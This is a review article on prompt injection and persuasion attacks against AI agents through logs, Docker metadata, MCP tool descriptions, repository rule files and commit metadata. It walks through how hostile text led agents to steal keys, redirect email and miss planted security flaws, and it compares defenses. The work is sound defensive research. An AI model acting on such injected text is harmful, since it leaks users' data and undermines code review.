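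A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model made that comparison, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand. At a company where a person approves repairs, that person would still have to approve the attacker's repair. But the agents often added accurate details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, and these would make it more convincing.

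The attack worked least often on a hotel booking application, where it still succeeded in 82% of trials. Outsiders could influence only the application's traces that recorded web addresses, and the standard encoding for addresses garbled the text, which accidentally sanitised it but helped only a little.

Two existing prompt-injection detectors, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2, missed every false diagnosis, and a third, DataSentinel, caught 15%. By contrast, ten conventional injections all failed against the setup that had been easiest to attack, and the agent often identified them as malicious. A company that tested its agent only with well-known injections could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

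### Replacing logged values with placeholders

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defense, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. For example, in the log line "User maria-lopez is not registered", the application's developers wrote everything except the username. AIOpsShield replaces the username with a label such as "User#12", so the agent can still see what kind of error occurred. The same name always gets the same label, so the agent can also tell whether one user or many caused the errors. People can still read the original log.

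The defender finds the values that need replacing by running the attack tool on their own application with a harmless canary as the injected text. Any part of the telemetry where the canary appears could also contain an outsider's words. A language model then drafts a template for each such record, separating the outsider's value from the application's own text. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield running, none succeeded.

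This is a stronger result than a detector's score, because the defense removes a sentence without having to judge whether it is hostile. The defense can still fail if the setup misses a place where outsiders' text appears, or if a record has too little structure for a template to match. The researchers recommend that a person check the templates. Developers would presumably also have to update them whenever they changed what the application logs.

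There is less evidence that agents work just as well with placeholders. The researchers gave an agent 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. It failed five of the tasks every time under both conditions, so those tasks could not have revealed any harm from the defense. All 12 tasks involved a misconfigured port or an unregistered database user, and the text of users' requests was probably irrelevant to these faults. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the defense did not hurt normal performance. That is true of this test, but an agent might do worse when an unusual request has caused the crash and the placeholder hides what was unusual about it.

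Metadata is harder to sanitize in security investigations because it may be evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system in which a language model studies intrusions into cloud storage, partly by watching decoy files that no legitimate user should touch. Intruders choose the names of the files they create or request, and the cloud provider logs those names exactly. Replacing all of them with placeholders could hide something important from an investigator. The paper proposes that such systems always treat logs as untrusted input.

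### Descriptions and labels in Docker

Docker is a widely used system for packaging software. A developer publishes a container image, which bundles a program with the files it needs to run, and other people download it from a registry such as Docker Hub. The developer writes the description of the image's repository there and can also add labels, which are short pieces of metadata, to the image itself.

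Docker's AI assistant, Ask Gordon, could read this metadata and use tools on the developer's behalf. *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker* (Cohen, 2025) reports an attack that began when a user asked the assistant to describe a Docker Hub repository. The repository's description directed the assistant to an outside web page with longer instructions, much as Tenable's filenames pointed to longer text in a file. The assistant followed the instructions, collecting records of the user's software builds and sending them, along with the chat history, to the researchers' server without asking the user for approval.

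Cohen, of the AI security company Pillar Security, argues that an allowlist of web domains would not have prevented the attack, because the first instruction came from Docker Hub itself. The first instruction did come from there, but the demonstrated attack also had to load an outside page and send data to an outside server. An allowlist that covered those requests would probably have stopped it.

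The security company Noma reported a similar attack through an image label. According to The Hacker News (2026), Ask Gordon read an instruction in the label and passed it to a gateway, the component that connects the assistant to its tools, which then used those tools to carry it out. In SecurityWeek's account of the findings, the assistant treated image metadata as safe, and the gateway treated whatever the assistant requested as authorised by the user. Neither checked where the request had started. The command-line version of Ask Gordon could run commands, but the desktop version could not, so the attack could only steal data there.

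Docker fixed both problems in Docker Desktop 4.50.0, released in November 2025. Ask Gordon now requires the user's confirmation before running tools that could send data out or reach sensitive resources. Docker also blocked a route Noma had found for leaking data. As with Google's fix, the model still reads the hostile text.

A user who asks what a repository contains wants to know what its description says, so replacing the description with a placeholder such as "Description#4" would have made the summary useless. Cohen suggests displaying metadata without acting on it, or refusing to follow URLs found in it. Software can enforce a rule about URLs, but it can't guarantee that the model will treat the rest of a description purely as information.

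### Tool descriptions are meant to guide the model

Ask Gordon's gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to outside tools and data. A program called a server offers the tools, and the harness, which the standard calls a client, requests a list of them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's July 2026 revision, gives the example of a weather tool with a name, a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema. The schema lists the inputs the tool accepts, with a note that the location should be a city name or zip code.

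The model decides whether to call a tool, and with what inputs, from the tool's description, without seeing its code. Whoever runs the server is therefore expected to instruct the model through that description. The specification encourages this in places, for example by suggesting that a shopping tool's description state how long a basket lasts so that the model can take this into account.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated an attack it called tool poisoning, in which a malicious server puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. The researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to a server offering a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read private files, including a login key, and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, and Cursor's agent followed them. Cursor asked the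 user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

In a second experiment, Cursor was also connected to a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The description of the adding tool contained a claim that all email had to go to a different address. The agent then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool, because having the description in its context was enough. Invariant Labs does not report how often either attack worked, and it sells products that protect agents, but the demonstrations show that both attacks are possible.

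Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, found that instructions can go anywhere in a tool's schema, so checking only the description would miss instructions in other fields. The current specification recommends that tool names contain only English letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, but, as with branch names, that still allows a short sentence.

### What the protocol says about trust

Annotations are a separate, optional set of claims about how a tool behaves. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March 2026 post lists the annotations, which include whether a tool only reads data and whether it might destroy something (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without these annotations is assumed to be able to change and destroy data.

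This rule is easy to apply because ordinary software can act on it. A client might skip confirmation for tools marked as read-only but ignore the mark when it comes from an unknown server, so an attacker running such a server couldn't avoid confirmation by falsely marking a tool as read-only.

It is less clear how a client would treat a description as untrusted. The November 2025 revision used broader wording and classed "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol (2025)). A client can ignore an annotation and still offer the tool, but if it withheld the description, the model would have to guess what the tool does from its name and inputs. In practice, the client has to decide whether to trust the server before it shows the model any of the server's text.

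The July 2026 specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them. Following the second recommendation would have shown the user the login key in Invariant Labs' first experiment. Neither measure is required, and both depend on users reading what they approve.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it. The specification allows the list of tools to change and gives servers a way to announce this, but a malicious server can skip the announcement. Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a cryptographic hash of each approved description, a short code that changes if the text does. If the hash changes, the client can refuse to use the tool until someone has reviewed the new description. A matching hash shows only that the text is unchanged, so this check doesn't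 help if the approved description was already malicious.

### Which defense fits which field?

| Field | Who writes it | What the agent needs from it | Most suitable defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username, address or header in a log | Anyone who can send a request | Usually only whether two values are the same | Replace the value with a placeholder |
| Docker Hub description or image label | Whoever publishes the software | Information about the software | Let the agent read it, but require approval for risky actions |
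| Tool name, description and schema | Whoever runs the server | Directions for using the tool | Approve the server and the full text, then check for changes |

An agent should never take instructions from a logged username, so a defender can remove the username's text without deciding whether it is hostile. A tool description, however, has to influence the model, so the defender must decide whose descriptions to accept. Nobody could approve every username in a busy service's logs, but a user may have only a few dozen tools, and their descriptions change fairly rarely. Approving a tool server is more like installing a program than opening a document, because the server's text can affect how the agent uses every other tool.

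Most repository fields are more like the Docker descriptions. A reviewing agent needs the commit message's description of a change, so replacing the message with a placeholder would remove useful information along with any instruction. A maintainer also couldn't approve each commit message before an agent reads it, because there are far too many messages from too many people.

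## How often do injected instructions work in controlled tests?

Maintainers who can't read every commit message before an agent does rely partly on the model to ignore injected instructions. In published tests, the share of injections that succeed ranges from none to nearly all, and much of this spread comes from differences between the tests.

### What a success rate depends on

A success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieved a stated result. It applies only to the setup tested, because it depends on the model, the harness, the message role of the hostile text, and the tools the agent can use. The metadata field limits how long an injected instruction can be and how natural it can sound. The user's request affects whether the agent reads the hostile text at all and whether obeying it would look like part of the task.

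Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In the log experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, an attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, even though a person might have rejected it. A stricter test might count an attack only if a secret arrives at a server the researchers control.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8 vary widely with the setting, so no single result fairly summarizes how easily the model can be misled. VentureBeat cites the model's May 2026 system card, Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model. When the model controlled a web browser, 31.5% of injection attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. For coding tasks, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 2.09%.

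### How a small chance accumulates

An attacker can open more than one pull request. Once a project accepts a filename containing an injected instruction, the instruction may also work each time an agent lists the directory, with no further effort from the attacker.

The table below is an illustrative calculation, not a test result. It assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with probability p, so the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

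| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 78.2% | 99.8% |

Real attempts are often not independent. VentureBeat quotes figures from a February 2026 Anthropic system card, which are now mainly of historical interest. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 98% after 20 attempts and almost exactly 100% after 200. Anthropic reported 78.6% after 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

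The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in a fifth of scenarios and never works in the rest, the success rate for a single attempt is 20%, and the share of scenarios with at least one success is still 20% after a thousand attempts. Repeating the same filename to the same agent may resemble this case more than the one in the table.

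The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker can learn from failures and change the wording. But a defender who notices the early attempts can block the account. To interpret a published rate, a reader needs to know whether it counts attempts or scenarios, and whether the attacker could adapt.

### Testing agents in live workflows

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in real GitHub workflows. For each run, its software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, and submits a pull request or issue containing the attack. The agent starts without a maintainer's approval. The software then checks what the agent did and deletes the repository.

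The five workflows use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They are the providers' own published examples, except that the researchers switched Google's workflow to the pull_request_target trigger so that it would have access to secrets when an outsider opened a pull request. Workflows of this kind are common. In September 2026, a GitHub search found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's component alone.

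Earlier benchmarks mostly simulated an agent's tools, which can give wrong results about whether an attack works. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, of which 14 succeeded on GitHub. The best simulator, AgentDojo, missed 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted success for eight others. The other two predicted failure every time, but agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did (80% against 74%) because most of the attacks failed.

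The simulators left out platform details that decided the outcome. For example, GitHub's standard action for fetching code leaves a token in the repository's folder by default, and a simulated shell has no such token. GitHub can also block an attack that looks dangerous in theory. One attack through an error log worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but GitHub never started the workflow when the same change came from an outsider's fork.

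### Project files were the central weakness

The study covers eleven named attacks. The researchers tried them in 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 worked against at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that they rated high severity. Sorting the 23 combinations by where the hostile text was gives a clear pattern:

| Location of the text | Attacker's aim | Combinations that worked |
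|---|---|---|
| Project configuration file | Steal credentials or mislead the review | 7 of 7 |
| Pull request description | Steal credentials or mislead the review | 3 of 6 |
| Pull request description | Run up the project's bill for the model | 4 of 4 |
| Issue description | Steal credentials or list private repositories | 1 of 6 |

The configuration files were rule files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md. A workflow that fetches a proposed change also fetches any rule file the contributor has added or altered. The harness then loads that file as the project's own guidance before the review begins, so a contributor can supply the instructions for reviewing their own unmerged change. In one attack, the added file narrowed the scope of the review, and Claude missed a deliberate security flaw that it had caught without the file.

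Isbarov and colleagues also delivered the same instructions through the pull request description. They made 14 comparisons, using two attacks on each of the seven models that had followed instructions in a rule file. In 10, the attack worked from the rule file but not from the description. In the other four, it worked from both.

Rewording made no difference in a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 paraphrase each of two attacks ten times for the rule file and ten times for the description. Every version in the rule file worked, and every version in the description failed.

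The results also depended on the model. Six of the nine models refused every instruction in a pull request or issue description except the attack on the project's bill. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted both rule-file attacks, much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the altered CLAUDE.md in the hackerbot-claw campaign. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and all affected providers have received the findings, so some of these attacks may no longer work.

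Each result rests on only five runs per model. On GitHub, the five runs always agreed, but the true success rates are still uncertain. The researchers calculate that five failures out of five are consistent with a true success rate as high as 43%.

The researchers also ran two of the Claude attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, using workflows they wrote themselves. The rule-file versions worked every time on both platforms. On Hugging Face, an attack through the description also stole a token in all five runs, although the same text had failed on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent did not separate the description from trusted settings, but they did not confirm this.

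*GitInject* has no results for titles, branch names, commit messages or filenames. The descriptions it tested can hold up to 65,536 characters, far more than a title, and the attack on the project's bill depended on that length. In the rule-file tests, the harness looks for a file called CLAUDE.md, but the instructions are in the file's contents, not its name.

### What the defenses stopped

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defenses against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks to see how much each defense impaired its normal work.

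| Defense | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All nine attacks |
| Not storing the token in the repository's folder | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Misleading reviews, theft of a Gemini key, model costs |
| Tool restriction | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Misleading reviews, model costs |
| Removing Markdown files before the review | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Attacks through the description, model costs |
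| Author filtering | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Hostile rule files that the project had already merged |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All nine attacks, though the agent could not merge code |
| Token setting, tool restriction and Markdown removal together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Misleading reviews through the description, model costs |
| The same three with author filtering | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None of the nine attacks |

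Restricting the agent's tools stopped the credential thefts by removing the shell commands it had used to find credentials. It did not stop misleading reviews, because an agent can leave a flaw out of its report without using a tool. It also did not stop the attack that ran up the project's bill. A pull request that used a description of the maximum permitted length cost the project $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused.

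Author filtering, which runs the agent only for people on a trusted list, stopped all nine attacks. This was almost guaranteed, because every attack came from someone outside the list. The filter also denies automated review to anyone else not on the list, and maintainers often want the most help with those people's contributions.

With advisory-only permissions, the agent can comment on a change but cannot merge it. All nine attacks still achieved their original aims. The agent could post a credential in a comment or overlook a planted flaw, which a maintainer who trusted the review might then merge. The restriction is still useful because it keeps the final decision with a person.

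The easiest improvement was a one-line setting that stops GitHub's fetching action from leaving its token in the folder. It did not hurt performance on the five ordinary tasks, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it even for projects that don't use an agent. A filter that removes Markdown files would miss some custom commands, because Gemini's command-line agent also loads them from another file format. The researchers did not test that format.

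### How the user's request changes the result

*GitInject* varied the attack and the workflow, while *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of attacks and varied the user's request. The researchers hid malicious code in the build or test files of 20 real projects, and an attack succeeded if the code sent a planted secret to their test server. The agent only has to run the code, so this is not a metadata attack or, strictly, a prompt injection. The study is still relevant because the user's request could also affect how an agent treats a hostile title or filename.

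The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. The task made a large difference:

| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The agent also warned the user in only 8.2% of runs when running tests, compared with 30.9% when installing a project, according to a separate breakdown. It had read the malicious file in most runs of both kinds. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent treats build files as something to inspect during setup, but treats test files as something to execute when running tests.

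The wording of the request had a smaller effect. The researchers grouped real prompts from social media into 15 styles and compared three of them (chatty and vague, very terse, and full of typing errors) with a plain baseline. Terse requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29% after adjustment for the task and the agent's other instructions, but the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.036). The researchers had also chosen the three styles because they stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which tends to exaggerate differences. Typing errors slightly raised the success rate, but the change could easily be due to chance.

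*Beyond the Payload* gives two conflicting explanations for the effect of terse requests. One passage suggests that they lead the agent to explore more thoroughly and discover the malicious file. In a later case study, however, the agent explored less. It made 37 tool calls instead of 52, ran fewer tests and never reached the malicious code. The second explanation is more convincing because terse requests did not make the agent warn users more often. Terse prompts are therefore not a reliable defense, since their apparent benefit may come from the agent doing less of the work.

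Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The warnings often came after the code had run.

### Rates from the laboratories

The system cards cover newer models than either study. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results of October 7, 2026, in which GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection. The indirect score is the relevant one for metadata fields, and it implies that about one attack in 35 succeeded.

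GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed the same gap. It failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker, but more often when attacks came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Anthropic's figures have improved too. For coding tasks, Digital Applied reports an attack success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The attacks adapted to the model, and each scenario allowed 200 attempts. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, it already covers all 200 attempts and is much more reassuring. Anthropic also reported that the closely related Mythos 5 had the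 best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

The rates above describe models that are no longer OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest, as both companies have since published newer system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on November 11.

The figures do not show which company's models are safer, because the companies test different attacks in different settings. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. A model can do well against known attacks and still fail against a new one. A maintainer also can't use a general rate for indirect injection to predict how often a hostile branch name would work.

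### Does the field itself make a difference?

None of these tests put the same text in a title, a commit message and a filename while keeping everything else constant, so they don't isolate the effect of the metadata field. That comparison would help defenders with limited time decide which field to deal with first.

The paired tests in *GitInject* come closest, but moving an instruction from a description to a rule file changes several things at once. The harness loads the file earlier and presents it as the project's own guidance, and Anthropic's component tells the model to "always read and follow" it. The formal message role may matter less than this framing. Li and colleagues found that one version of Claude Code ranked commit messages above rule files, but the *GitInject* results don't show that commit messages are as persuasive as rule files, because the model isn't similarly told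 to follow them.

To test the effect of the metadata field alone, researchers would need a short instruction that fits in every field. Branch names cannot contain spaces, so they would have to hyphenate the instruction in every field or accept a small difference in the text. They would also need to keep the message role and the user's request the same across fields, then repeat the test with a different role. Otherwise, a high success rate for commit messages might only show that the harness put them in a role with too much authority.

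## Can metadata sway an agent without instructing it?

A metadata field can influence an agent without instructing it, by offering apparent evidence. For example, a commit may carry the name of a respected engineer, or its message may claim that the change passed every security check. If a reviewing agent trusts the name or the claim and looks less closely, a flaw can get through review.

Defenses against injected instructions don't work well here, because the text contains no command for a filter to find and many honest commits use similar words. Message roles probably help less too. A low-authority role discourages a model from following instructions in the text, but the model should still use the text as information.

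### The same code with different context

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether individual functions (short sections of a program) were safe or vulnerable, and varied only the text around the code. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its repaired version, plus 1,242 vulnerable Java functions and 970 vulnerable Python functions.

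They looked for three effects that psychologists first described in people. In the halo effect, a good impression of someone in one respect improves judgments about unrelated matters. In the framing effect, people choose differently when the same facts are presented differently. In the anchoring effect, a judgment stays too close to the first information received.

| Effect | What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average susceptibility |
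|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | The author's reputation | An experienced engineer or contributor | A newcomer | 18.4% |
| Framing | The wording of the task | Stress on clearing safe code or confirming compliance | Stress on missed flaws or violations | 33.2% |
| Anchoring | The result of an earlier check | The code passed | The code failed | 23.5% |

Susceptibility is based on recall, the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags. The researchers took the gap in recall between the alarming and reassuring versions, ignored its direction, and divided it by the model's recall with a neutral prompt:

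susceptibility = |R(alarming) − R(reassuring)| / R(neutral)

For example, a model might flag 80% of vulnerable functions with a neutral prompt, 84% with alarming context and 68% with reassuring context. Its susceptibility would be the 16-point gap between the last two divided by the neutral 80%, or 20%. Part of that gap can come from extra flags in the alarming version, so the 18.4% for the halo effect doesn't mean that a respected author's name makes a model miss 18.4% of flaws.

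The framing of the task had the largest effect, but a contributor normally does not control it. When the prompt stressed the benefits of correctly clearing safe code, recall on the C and C++ functions averaged 25 points lower than with a neutral prompt. A maintainer who is tired of false alarms could cause a similar drop by mentioning them in the agent's instructions.

The code author's reputation affected the five open-source models about six times as much as the three commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed almost unaffected on C and C++ because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out in its average. Attributing the code to a senior security engineer instead of a junior developer led it to clear 12 vulnerable functions it would otherwise have flagged and to flag 15 it would otherwise have cleared.

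### More willing to flag code, but no better at finding flaws

When alarming context led models to flag more of the vulnerable functions, they also flagged more of the repaired ones. Across 48 combinations of model, effect and wording, each extra percentage point of recall came with about one extra point of false positives (slope 0.994, r = 0.965). If the context had made the models look more closely, recall should have risen without more false positives. Shahriar and colleagues compare the context to a volume knob that controls how readily a model calls code vulnerable.

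The models' explanations support this. GPT-5.2 tended to react against the security engineer's reputation. It flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt mentioned that engineer. It identified the real flaw in two of them, was partly right about two more, and gave a wrong explanation for the other five.

The models were also poor at this task to begin with. Half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the functions the models flagged were vulnerable, about the same as random flagging would achieve. When a model can learn so little from the code, the surrounding text can have a large influence on its answer. The halo effect was about twice as large for flaws that require following a program's state to detect (17.0 points) as for flaws with a recognizable pattern (8.6 points).

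Shahriar and colleagues call this bias rather than sensible use of context, partly because closer inspection should not produce more false alarms. That argument isn't conclusive, because a reviewer with good reason to think a change is risky might sensibly flag it on weaker evidence, which would increase both detections and false alarms. But using an author's reputation this way is justified only if the information is true, and a stranger can make up most of the metadata in a pull request.

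### False assurances do more harm than false alarms

A commit message that claims the code passed its checks resembles a report from a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat such reports, using 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. Their analyzer produced notes about specific operations, such as whether the code checks a value before using it. They then falsified some of the notes. A false assurance claimed that a missing check existed, and a false alarm claimed that an existing check was missing.

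Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances significantly lowered the detection of real flaws in five of the 11 model configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

To compare the two, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved the model's verdicts toward its own claim:

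A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers repaired ones. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero. Across seven models the researchers tested after settling on their hypothesis, A averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

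The difference seems to come mainly from whether the model checks the claim. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, which gave it a reason to move on rather than something to look for. When the researchers asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

This finding qualifies the volume-knob account, but the two are compatible. A model can't check an author's reputation or an overall "failed" verdict against a specific line of code, so such context may make it more or less suspicious. By contrast, the notes in *Trusting the Tool* concerned specific operations that the model could inspect.

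An attacker would also want to supply assurances. A harness can remove one opportunity to do so by taking test results directly from the service that ran the tests and ignoring any reported in a contributor's message.

### Why did adversarial comments fail?

Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026, *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*) and Shahriar and colleagues both found that crafted metadata could suppress most detections in simulated reviews. However, the commercial models that Shahriar and colleagues tested kept more than half of their detections.

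Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, reported a much more reassuring result. Thornton wrote 100 short vulnerable programs and added comments with false assurances about the code, such as claims of an earlier security review. Across eight models, including the frontier models of the time, the change in detection ranged from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of 5. None of the changes was statistically significant, and more elaborate comments worked no better.

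The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.3 appear in both Thornton's study and that of Shahriar and colleagues. LLaMA 3.3 was among the most susceptible models in one, but its detection rate fell only from 72% to 71% in the other. Several differences between the tests probably matter more:

- **Difficulty.** Most of Thornton's programs had 15 to 60 lines and one flaw that conventional tools could detect. Without comments, the commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws, so they had little reason to rely on anything else. This is probably the most important difference for those models, but LLaMA 3.3 missed 28% of the flaws and still had room to be influenced.
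- **Placement.** In their main experiment, Shahriar and colleagues put the context in the user's request, where a model has good reason to believe it. Thornton put the claims in the code under review. The susceptibility figures may therefore overstate the effect of the same claim in a commit message.
- **Quality of the argument.** Mitropoulos and colleagues also found that generic claims of authority or correctness gave attackers no reliable advantage in 264 tests, and sometimes made the reviewing agent suspicious. Arguments tailored to the particular change were far more effective. Thornton's comments were written in advance and never adapted to a model's responses.
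- **Amount of text.** Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports tests of seven models on 100 malicious or abusive scripts that contained reassuring comments addressed to AI. The effect depended on the type of model and the ratio of comments to code.

Thornton's test could also have missed a small effect, since it ran each combination only once. LLaMA 3.3's average barely changed because the model lost 12 detections and gained 11, and it's impossible to tell from a single run how many of these changes the comments caused. The scoring counted a flaw as detected if the answer contained a suitable keyword, so a model could get credit for repeating a comment. A small audit found one such case in 14 answers, which suggests this was not a major problem.

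Thornton's result is good evidence that a capable model will usually report an obvious flaw even when a comment vouches for the code. It is much weaker evidence that a model will report subtle flaws or resist persuasive descriptions. Newer models have also replaced all those tested in these studies.

### Judging the code before reading the description

One response is to have the agent review the code before it sees any claims about the code. Liu and Gao tried this by asking a model for a verdict, then showing it the analyzer's notes and letting it reconsider. This made true notes more useful, but raised detection by only about 5 points when the notes gave false assurances. They tested it only on their development data, so the evidence is preliminary. One likely weakness is that the model could still abandon a correct first verdict after reading an assurance.

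Thornton tested a stricter version that reviews the code once with comments and once without, then keeps every finding from either review. A reassuring comment therefore can't cancel a finding from the review without comments. This version detected 96.1% of the flaws, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary review of code with adversarial comments. However, it requires two reviews instead of one and keeps the false alarms from both, which Thornton did not measure.

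### Withholding claims or checking them separately

Mitropoulos and colleagues tested withholding descriptive text from pull requests that reintroduced known flaws and had misled Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool. Removing the description restored detection in 16 of 32 cases. When they also removed the commit message and code comments, detection returned in 12 of the other 16. The reviewing agents had accepted the remaining four even with a bland description, so persuasion did not cause those misses.

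This is strong evidence for withholding metadata, but only for flaws that the agent can find from the code. Removing a single field may also not be enough. Removing the description helped in 12 of 17 cases with Claude Code but in only 4 of 15 with CodeRabbit, which seemed to rely more on commit messages and comments.

Withholding metadata can also remove useful information. Liu and Gao found that recall fell by 10 points when they removed true assurances. Thornton advises against stripping comments because one DeepSeek model's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them, although Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did better.

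Telling the model to distrust the context is easier but less reliable. Even with the strongest warning Shahriar and colleagues tried, crafted metadata made the open-source models miss between 39% and 88% of the flaws they had previously detected. The warning helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro considerably but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 somewhat easier to mislead. In *Trusting the Tool*, the most promising change to the prompt's wording failed when the researchers retested it on new functions.

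Liu and Gao had more success with a separate model call that checked each claim against the code before the review. The reviewing model received a list of the claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model's 6-point gain was not statistically significant. In earlier tests, listing the contradicted claims also worked better than silently removing them.

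Reading the code can show whether a function checks its input, but not whether the author is an expert or a security team approved the change. A sensible policy is therefore to check claims about the code's behavior separately, and to withhold claims about expertise or approval unless the harness can get that information from a trusted source.

### Checking authorship by signature

Git does not verify author names, so they are easy to fake. GitHub uses the commit's email address to link to the real person's profile, which can make a forgery more convincing. SC Media describes a demonstration in which Manifold Security put a trusted developer's name and email address on a malicious commit, and a reviewer built on Claude approved it. The demonstration shows that this can happen, but not how often.

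Commit signing is a better check. The author signs the commit with a private cryptographic key, and the platform verifies the signature with the matching public key registered to the author's account. A stranger can copy the author's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

However, few people sign their commits. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier research in which 95.4% of users did not. Vanderbilt University's *Who's Pushing the Code* (2025), a summary of a study of GitHub impersonation, attributes this partly to inconvenience. It adds that impersonation is hard to detect because GitHub treats it like ordinary collaboration, in which people often submit commits someone else wrote.

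If a project's maintainers sign all their own commits, the harness can reject or relabel any unsigned commit that carries a maintainer's name, even if some outside contributors don't sign theirs. For outside contributors' commits, it can replace the Git author name with the account name.

A valid signature still proves only that someone with the key signed the commit, not that the code is safe or that the person deserves trust. Mitropoulos and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a compression tool in which a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor that went undetected for months. A signature would not have exposed it. An agent that treats "verified" as a sign of quality would again be subject to the halo effect, this time from a more convincing label.

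### What a reviewer loses without the stated purpose

Human reviewers use much of the information that these defenses would remove. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that reviewers consider an author's experience, past interactions and ownership of the code along with technical evidence. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes review as reconstructing a colleague's intent and weighing it against the project's needs.

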